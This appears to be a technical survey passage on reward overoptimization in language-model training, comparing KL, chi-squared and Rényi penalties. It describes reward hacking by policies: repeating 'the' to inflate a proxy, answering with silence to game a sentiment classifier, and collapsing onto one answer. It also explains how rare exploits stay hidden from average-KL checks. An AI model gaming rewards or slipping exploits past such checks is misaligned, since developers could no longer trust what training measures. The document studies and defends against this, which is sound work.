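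This is weaker evidence than it looks for the kind of exploit that Kwa and colleagues describe. The heavier tail appears in rewards under the attacking policy, while the theorem is about rewards under the reference policy. A distribution can also have a heavier tail than a normal distribution without being heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The attack also removed the prompt before scoring, which no ordinary training run does. The experiment does show that normal-looking rewards in a sample from the reference policy do not guarantee how rewards will be distributed later in training.

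In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the tails heavy. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO against a small reward model and raised the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping its sign. Under a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising with KL while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. Because the transformation preserves the ranking of responses, it would affect only an optimizer that responds to the size of a reward, not best-of-n. The penalty coefficient stayed at 1, so the transformation may also have changed the penalty's strength relative to the reward, and heavy tails may not fully explain the result.

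### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem proves that such a policy exists, not that an optimizer will reach it. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards have a maximum and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to its maximum.

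How much a cap on reward helps depends on how low it is. In the example with the x^(−3) tail, clipping all rewards at 10,000 makes the construction at t = 100,000 useless, but it lowers the average reward of the construction at t = 1,000 only from 16.49 to 16.44. With clipping at 10, no policy at 0.0024 nats could gain more than about 0.31. But clipping can introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If developers clip its reward, it has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

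Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses it samples. At t = 1,000, a run with a million episodes has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of sampling even one response from the exploited group at its initial probability. Best-of-n also has difficulty reaching the group, because it makes no response more than n times as likely. Giving the group a probability of 1% takes at least ten million samples, which produces a KL divergence of about 15 nats instead of 0.15.

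A policy is much more likely to find a large exploit if smaller ones lead to it. Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and created a proxy by adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a KL of 0.5. Midway through the run, the model wrote reasonable text with too many "the"s. Later its responses consisted largely of the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Every additional "the" increased the reward, so the policy could reach the extreme case gradually instead of by luck. Kwa and colleagues caution that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

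They think ordinary penalized training is more likely to increase both reward and KL than to shrink KL to zero. The problem is worse if developers pass the average reward through a function with an upper limit before subtracting the penalty. Further increases in reward then soon stop improving the objective, and the best remaining way to improve it is to reduce KL. Nearly optimal policies therefore have a huge proxy reward, almost no KL and almost no true improvement.

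Errors and true reward are not independent, but this does not rule out the exploit, because the low-KL policy can be constructed whatever the relation between the two. Only the favourable results for light tails and the results on thresholds require independence.

### Changing only the final answer

An exploit can also produce a small KL divergence because it affects only a few tokens. Ye and colleagues argue that this is one reason the models they rewarded for agreeing with themselves collapsed onto a single answer.

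Ye and colleagues' lemma on "answer-only collapse" concerns the penalty used in GRPO, which sums a nonnegative term for every token that departs from the reference policy. The reward depends only on the final answer. Changing the answer alone adds to the penalty at a few positions, rather than the many affected when the reasoning changes too. They conclude that training will concentrate its changes on the answer.

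A KL penalty may do little to deter an exploit. Suppose the reference policy answers a problem with "7" 1% of the time, whatever its reasoning, and training makes it write "7" every time. The KL divergence is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. With the penalty coefficient of 0.005 that Ye and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.023, compared with a reward of 1 for agreement. Averaged over a solution of 1,000 tokens, the divergence would be 0.0046 nats per token, which would make the policy look as if it had barely changed.

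The proof is informal, though, and it compares only two options. When KL divergence is measured over whole responses, the smallest change that makes a policy always give a particular answer is to keep only the complete solutions that already lead to it. Suppose half of the reference policy's lines of reasoning lead to "7" with a probability of 99% and the other half with a probability of 1%. Always selecting solutions that end in "7" gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, while leaving the reasoning unchanged and overwriting the answer gives 2.31 nats. Overwriting never gives a smaller divergence than selecting, so the KL penalty alone can't explain why training would prefer overwriting.

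Ye and colleagues also explain that different problems share the parameters that produce answer tokens, so an update that makes "7" more likely on one problem can make it more likely on all of them. A small penalty then fails to stop the change. They report that training was stable when they blocked updates from the answer tokens, which supports this explanation, but they changed the reward at the same time.

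### Behaviour the reference policy can't rule out

The reference policy is only a model of how people write or act. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a small KL divergence from such a model doesn't imply a small KL divergence from the people it imitates. If people never do something and the model does it 0.1% of the time, the model is still an excellent imitation, only 0.001 nats away from them. But a policy identical to the model has zero KL divergence from the model and infinite KL divergence from the people.

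The main theorem concerns an idealized reference policy that predicts people by Bayesian inference. The policy weighs every computable hypothesis about how they act and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. A hypothesis that has predicted people well so far can be altered to predict the same behaviour until an event that has never happened occurs, and nearly optimal pursuit of some reward from then on. No past observation can distinguish the two versions. If the altered program is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.

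The reference policy therefore has to give the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of roughly 2^(−Δ) after the event, even if no person would behave that way. A policy that behaves this way has a KL divergence from the reference policy of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, over its whole lifetime. Δ depends on how much code it takes to describe the reward, the event, the search for a good plan, and one number that sets how close to optimal the behaviour must be. It doesn't depend on how long the policy acts. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

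It is less certain that the bound is small in practice. If all that code came to 1,000 bits, the bound would be about 690 nats, far above the KL budgets in most overoptimization studies. But spread over a million tokens, it would be only 0.0007 nats per token. The theorem is therefore most worrying for agents that act for a long time under a per-token limit.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model. The model played a teacher chatting with a student, and its reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The open model Mixtral served as both the student and the reference policy. The policy's architecture limited its total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

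With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few empty replies accounted for most of the KL. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing it added almost no KL. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which added KL only once and made room for more replies. With 10 nats, the teacher could not always keep the exchange silent, but it used nearly all its budget trying to.

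GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat policy 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy 89% of the time. With the same total KL budget, a longer chat had a lower KL per token, but the share of silent turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

They also doubt that a policy 10 nats from Mixtral is 10 nats from real conversations. A policy that always behaved in a way found in one of 22,000 real conversations would be 10 nats away, and they find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test the theorem itself, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor and the silence was simple for reasons unrelated to being optimal. But it does show how a policy can add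 to its KL divergence when it starts a simple habit and then add almost nothing by continuing it.

They propose a more pessimistic reference policy as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns, and the remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. With high probability, KL from this policy is at least as large as KL from the people themselves, so a limit on the first also limits the second. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

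### What to inspect besides the mean

Most of these exploits are easy to see in the log ratios that experimenters already collect when they estimate KL. In the heavy-tailed example at t = 1,000, 99% of the log ratios are −0.01 and 1% are 16.1. A histogram or a list of the largest values shows both groups, while the mean of 0.15 shows neither.

The sample has to be large enough to contain the exploit. A 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs in a share q of responses requires a sample of about 3/q responses, which is 300 at t = 1,000 and 30,000 at t = 100,000. If the sample misses the exploit, the estimated KL is very slightly negative, which most people would read as no change.

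Log ratios should also be averaged separately for each prompt. A policy that always gives a one-in-a-billion response on one prompt in a thousand, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL of 20.7 nats on that prompt but an overall mean of only 0.02. Within a response, plotting the running total of the log ratio against token position would show the early rise when the teacher switches to silence, or a sudden change at the final answer, both of which a per-token average would hide.

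In the heavy-tailed example, removing the 1% of responses with the highest proxy rewards at t = 1,000 lowers the average proxy reward from 16.5 to 1.5, where it started. When so few responses account for the whole gain, somebody should read them and check their gold rewards individually. A quick test is to compare the gain with σ√(2K), the bound for normal rewards. At t = 1,000, the gain is 15, far above the bound of 0.48.

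Tail plots of the reference rewards can give a warning before training starts, but they need careful interpretation. The Hill estimator changes when one adds a constant to every reward, even though a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. It is also designed for power laws, so it can miss other heavy tails such as the lognormal. Neither the Hill estimator nor a Q–Q plot can rule out an exploit too rare to appear in the sample.

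The danger of a suspicious response found by a search depends on both its reward and its reference probability p₀. Under exponential tilting, a response with an extra reward of G becomes common once G exceeds roughly β·log(1/p₀). The best sequence that Kwa and colleagues found for Starling had an extra reward of about 2.57 and a log(1/p₀) of 1,340 nats, so it would become common only if β were below about 0.002. A response with the same extra reward but a reference probability of one in a million would become common at any β below about 0.19.

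## Divergences that register rare, extreme changes

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so a response that the policy gives 1% of the time adds only 0.16 nats even if it has become ten million times as likely. Averaging the ratio itself would add 100,000. Several standard divergences average the ratio or something similar.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of the density ratio ρ over the optimized policy's responses, minus 1. It also equals the average of (ρ − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. Some papers halve it, so published values can differ by a factor of two.

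The Rényi divergence has an adjustable order α, which sets how much weight large ratios get:

D_α = log[average of ρ^(α−1)] / (α − 1)

where the average is again over the optimized policy. D_α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), and as α grows without limit it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Raising α never lowers D_α, so

KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) ≤ log(largest ρ)

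In the two-response example, where A rises from 50% to 90%, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.368 nats, χ² is 0.64, the order-2 Rényi divergence is 0.495 nats, and the maximum log ratio is 0.588 nats. The three measures in nats are equal if and only if every response the policy still gives has become more likely by the same factor. Quantilizers have this property, and so does a reference policy restricted to passing responses.

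### Best-of-n on each scale

Mroueh extended his proof of the best-of-n KL bound to these measures. The density ratio of best-of-n is n·u^(n−1), where u is a response's rank. The average of its α-th power over the reference policy is n^α / [α(n−1) + 1], which gives

D_α = log{n^α / [α(n−1) + 1]} / (α − 1)

At α = 2 this is log[n²/(2n−1)]. Since it also equals log(1 + χ²), removing the logarithm and subtracting 1 gives

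χ² = n²/(2n−1) − 1 = (n−1)²/(2n−1)

As α tends to infinity, D_α approaches log n, because the largest ratio is n. As with KL, these values are exact if no responses tie and upper bounds otherwise.

| n | KL, in nats | Order-2 Rényi, in nats | Maximum log ratio, in nats | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.39 | 1.29 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.47 | 4.16 | 31.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.22 | 6.91 | 499 |
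| 60,000 | 10.00 | 10.31 | 11.00 | 29,999 |

The three measures in nats stay within one nat of each other because best-of-n spreads its extra probability over many high-ranking responses, so switching from KL to another of these measures hardly changes the plot for best-of-n alone.

The largest probability ratio limits how often a rare exploit can appear in a way that KL divergence can't. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so an exploit with reference probability p appears with probability at most np, whatever the reward model does and even if responses tie. Another policy with the same KL divergence may produce the exploit far more often. The table takes three limits from best-of-1,000 and shows how often a policy within each limit could produce a rare exploit.

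| Limit on the policy | Exploit with p = one in a million | Exploit with p = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 5.91 nats | 48% | 32% |
| χ² of 499 | 2.2% | 0.07% |
| Largest ratio of 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

A KL budget restricts rare exploits, but the limit tightens only with the logarithm of their rarity. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer lowers the worst case by only a third.

### The heavy-tailed example again

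In the previous section's heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence fell towards zero as the reward threshold t rose, even though the average proxy reward stayed near 16.5. The other measures behave differently.

| t | KL, in nats | Order-1.5 Rényi | Order-2 Rényi | Maximum log ratio | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 11.5 | 10⁴ |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 7.0 | 11.5 | 16.1 | 10⁵ |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 20.7 | 10⁶ |
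| 100,000 | 0.0024 | 7.0 | 16.1 | 25.3 | 10⁷ |

From t = 1,000 to t = 100,000, χ² rises from about 10⁵ to 10⁷ while the KL divergence falls by a factor of about 60. For this tail, the order-1.5 Rényi divergence is nearly constant, while divergences of lower order fall and those of higher order rise. The policy at t = 1,000 has a smaller KL divergence than the KL formula gives for best-of-2, but its χ² matches that of best-of-200,000 and its largest ratio matches that of best-of-10,000,000.

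A high χ² doesn't prove that anything is wrong, however. If a policy opens every response with a harmless phrase that the reference policy uses once in a thousand responses, its χ² is at least 999.

### A limit on how far an average can move

For any function f of the response, such as a proxy reward or a gold reward, χ² limits the change in its average:

|average of f under π − average of f under π₀| ≤ √(χ² · Var₀(f))

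Here Var₀(f) is the variance of f under the reference policy. The change in the average of f equals the average, under the reference policy, of the product of (ρ − 1) and f's deviation from its reference mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most √(χ² · Var₀(f)).

A policy with a χ² of 1 therefore can't change any quantity's average by more than that quantity's standard deviation under the reference policy. In the heavy-tailed example, the proxy reward has a variance of 0.75, so a gain of 15 requires a χ² of at least 300 but no minimum KL divergence.

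The chi-squared limit holds only if the reward has finite variance. If the tail is heavier, with P(X > x) = x^(−1.5), the average reward is 3 but the variance is infinite. The same construction then raises the average to about 33, with a χ² of 0.1 at t = 1,000,000 and 0.01 at t = 100,000,000. Chi-squared, like KL, can therefore stay small while the average rises a lot, but only with heavier tails than KL requires. More generally, limiting the Rényi divergence of order α limits the gain if the reward has a finite moment of order α/(α−1). Limiting the largest ratio requires only a finite average.

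The inequality is also loose for large changes. If rewards are normal and optimization shifts their mean by s standard deviations, χ² is e^(s²) − 1. A shift of three standard deviations gives a χ² of about 8,100, so the upper bound on the gain is 90 standard deviations.

### Replacing KL in preference training

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization. Their case rests on how inaccurate a reward model can become as the policy moves. If its mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is ε², then by the same argument as above, the average size of its error under the new policy is at most

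√[(1 + χ²) · ε²]

So χ² measures how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to the new policy.

χPO changes one line of DPO. It replaces DPO's implicit reward, β·log ρ, with β·(ρ + log ρ), which corresponds to penalizing the KL divergence plus half the χ² divergence. The KL term is included because a penalty on χ² alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, which DPO's derivation doesn't allow.

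The combined penalty greatly reduces the largest possible density ratio. If rewards span a range R, the optimum under a KL penalty can make a response up to e^(R/β) times as likely, while under the combined penalty the factor is at most 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses. A safe response has a reference probability of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have rewards of 1 and 0. The fourth has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. Suppose each rare response has a probability of 0.0005 and the developer has 1,000 comparisons. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the learned reward model may rank the two in the wrong order.

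With β = 0.05, exponential tilting produces the worthless rare response 96% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.25 to 0.02. The combined penalty produces it 0.5% of the time, and the average rises to 0.50. Tilting also does well here with a larger β, reaching an average of 0.47 at β = 0.15. But Huang and colleagues show, with a more elaborate example, that no choice of β lets DPO improve with more data as quickly as χPO does.

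The main theorem about χPO says that it competes with any policy that the reference policy covers well, meaning any policy with a small χ² divergence from it. The theorem assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two responses' rewards determines how often people prefer one to the other. The paper also proves that no algorithm can have this kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences.

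χPO was tested on summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's summaries beat a baseline. The table shows the win rates, with standard errors over three training runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
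| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

χPO tolerates long training and weak penalties much better. It is less clear that it reaches a higher peak, since the best results in the table are within one standard error of each other. The comparison at equal β also favours χPO, because its penalty includes DPO's KL term and adds another. Huang and colleagues found that χPO stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL at the same β, so some of its advantage may come from stronger regularization of any kind. A plot of win rate against KL for both methods would help to separate the two explanations.

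Other researchers have taken up the idea. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) develops a theory for a general family of penalties that includes KL and χ², citing the reported benefits of alternatives to KL as its motivation. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) describes a version of its own algorithm with a combined KL and χ² penalty. (Its appendix says that its χ², which includes the factor of one half, is never smaller than KL. The two-response example is a counterexample, with 0.32 against 0.368.)

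### Replacing KL when sampling

In best-of-n sampling, n controls both how much the developer searches and how far the policy moves. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this causes trouble when the reward model is imperfect. Take any target policy, and let C be its χ² from the reference policy plus 1. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the true reward of best-of-n falls short of the target's by at most

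R·C/n + √(n·ε²)

where ε² is again the reward model's mean squared error on reference responses. More samples shrink the first term, because good responses are more likely to turn up, but enlarge the second, because so are overrated ones. The second term matches the χ² of best-of-n, which is about n/2. They also construct cases in which the loss really does grow this way.

Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can have a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible algorithm's shortfall is proportional to ε. Best-of-n matches that rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if the target policy's largest density ratio is small. It is therefore at a disadvantage when a good policy has a moderate average density ratio but a few very large ones.

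Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the policy that maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty on half of χ². It works as follows.

1. Draw n responses and score them with the reward model.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the weights max(0, (reward − λ)/β) average 1.
3. Go through the responses and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted.

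Suppose five responses have rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and β is 0.2. The cutoff is 0.33, so the two worst responses are never picked, and the others have probabilities of 7%, 27% and 67%. Exponential tilting with the same β would pick the top response 83% of the time. The difference grows quickly as β shrinks, because tilting weights responses exponentially and this method weights them linearly.

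For a fixed β, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n, so drawing more samples doesn't cause overoptimization beyond a set limit. The method needs roughly R/β samples, up to a logarithmic factor, while rejection sampling from the tilted policy can need about e^(R/β).

Huang and colleagues compared the χ² method with best-of-8,192 on three sets of test questions, using Phi-3-Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, and four reward models. On grade-school mathematics with the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the model's ordinary responses, while the χ² method raised it by 0.9%, with standard errors of about 1 point. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy slightly more than the χ² method did, by 13.1% against 12.4%. The χ² method had the higher average in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically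 significant.

The comparison used the best β for the χ² method but a fixed n for best-of-n, so it doesn't show how well best-of-n would do with a tuned n. Huang and colleagues suspect that the test questions explain the small differences. An answer is either right or wrong, and the best policy makes every correct response more likely by the same factor. Its average and largest ratios are therefore equal, and their theory predicts that best-of-n does well in that case.

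### Measuring χ² on the states visited

Small changes to each action can add up when an agent takes many actions in a row. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the example of a controller that doses insulin for a simulated diabetes patient. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the original policy each time takes similar actions, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. They therefore measure divergence between the policies' occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that each policy encounters over a whole run.

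They define a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive in the situations that a base policy encounters. If each reward's gain over the base policy is measured in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r

This follows from the inequality for averages. The standardized proxy is r times the standardized true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − r², and optimization can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²).

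For best-of-n with normal proxy rewards and a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and true rewards, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.6 standard deviations at n = 4 but doesn't guarantee any gain at n = 64. If the two rewards are jointly normal, the actual gains are 0.9 and 2.1. The guaranteed gains are lower because the formula also covers cases in which all the proxy's errors are concentrated in the outputs the policy shifts toward.

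Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments. The language-model experiment used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher values are better, and those for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
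|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from measuring states as well as actions, and switching from KL to χ² added little. χ² made a large difference only in the gridworld. When the penalty covered states alone, KL did slightly better than χ² in the pandemic simulation (−10.24 against −10.68). Laidlaw and colleagues also report that χ² worked over a wider range of coefficients, which matters in practice because the true reward can't be observed and so can't be used to tune the coefficient.

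The last two columns have no separate entries for the language model because the two kinds of divergence are equivalent when a model writes a single response to a prompt. They differ when the model holds a conversation or uses tools. Kwa and colleagues point out that KL measured on states is still weak with heavy tails, because the same construction works there.

### What these measures cost

The average of a ratio is much harder to estimate than the average of its logarithm. If optimization has shifted normal rewards by 10 nats, a few hundred responses are enough to estimate the KL, but estimating 1 + χ² to within 10% takes about 50 billion responses. Most of that average comes from responses with log ratios near 30, which appear about once in 250,000 draws, so a smaller sample usually gives an estimate that is far too low. The order-1.5 Rényi divergence is a compromise, with about 15,000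 responses needed to estimate its average to within 10%.

If the sample contains no exploits, these estimates fail just as the KL estimate does. The largest ratio is even harder to estimate, because the highest ratio in a sample is only a lower bound on it. Best-of-n is an exception, because its largest ratio can be derived from the procedure.

The ratio of two policies' occupancy measures usually has no formula. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the policies' states and actions apart and used its output as an estimate of the log ratio. The χ² penalty takes the exponential of that output, so an error of 1 in the log ratio changes the penalty by a factor of 2.7.

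χ² is also hard to interpret for long texts because it compounds across tokens. If each of 1,000 independent tokens has a χ² of 0.02, the whole response has a χ² of about 400 million. The order-2 Rényi divergence adds across tokens instead, giving 19.8 nats, which is easier to compare with a KL value. A limit on each token's probability ratio also compounds. If every token can become 1.1 times as likely, a 200-token response can become 190 million times as likely.

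KL also has the opposite fault, which none of these measures fixes: changes in style inflate it. log(1 + χ²) is never smaller than KL, so a PPO run that ends 50 nats from its starting point has a χ² of at least 5 × 10²¹, even if most of the change is irrelevant to the reward. Computing χ² between the two policies' distributions of proxy scores would exclude such changes, but it requires enough high-scoring reference responses.

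Few published overoptimization curves use any of these units, and even the researchers who recommend χ² penalties plot their results against other quantities. Huang, Zhan and colleagues plot win rate against training progress and report the KL divergence beside it. Huang, Block and colleagues use the sample count and β, and Laidlaw and colleagues use the penalty coefficient. A curve plotted against χ² can therefore be compared with few published results, except for best-of-n, where the formulas above convert any published sample count to χ².
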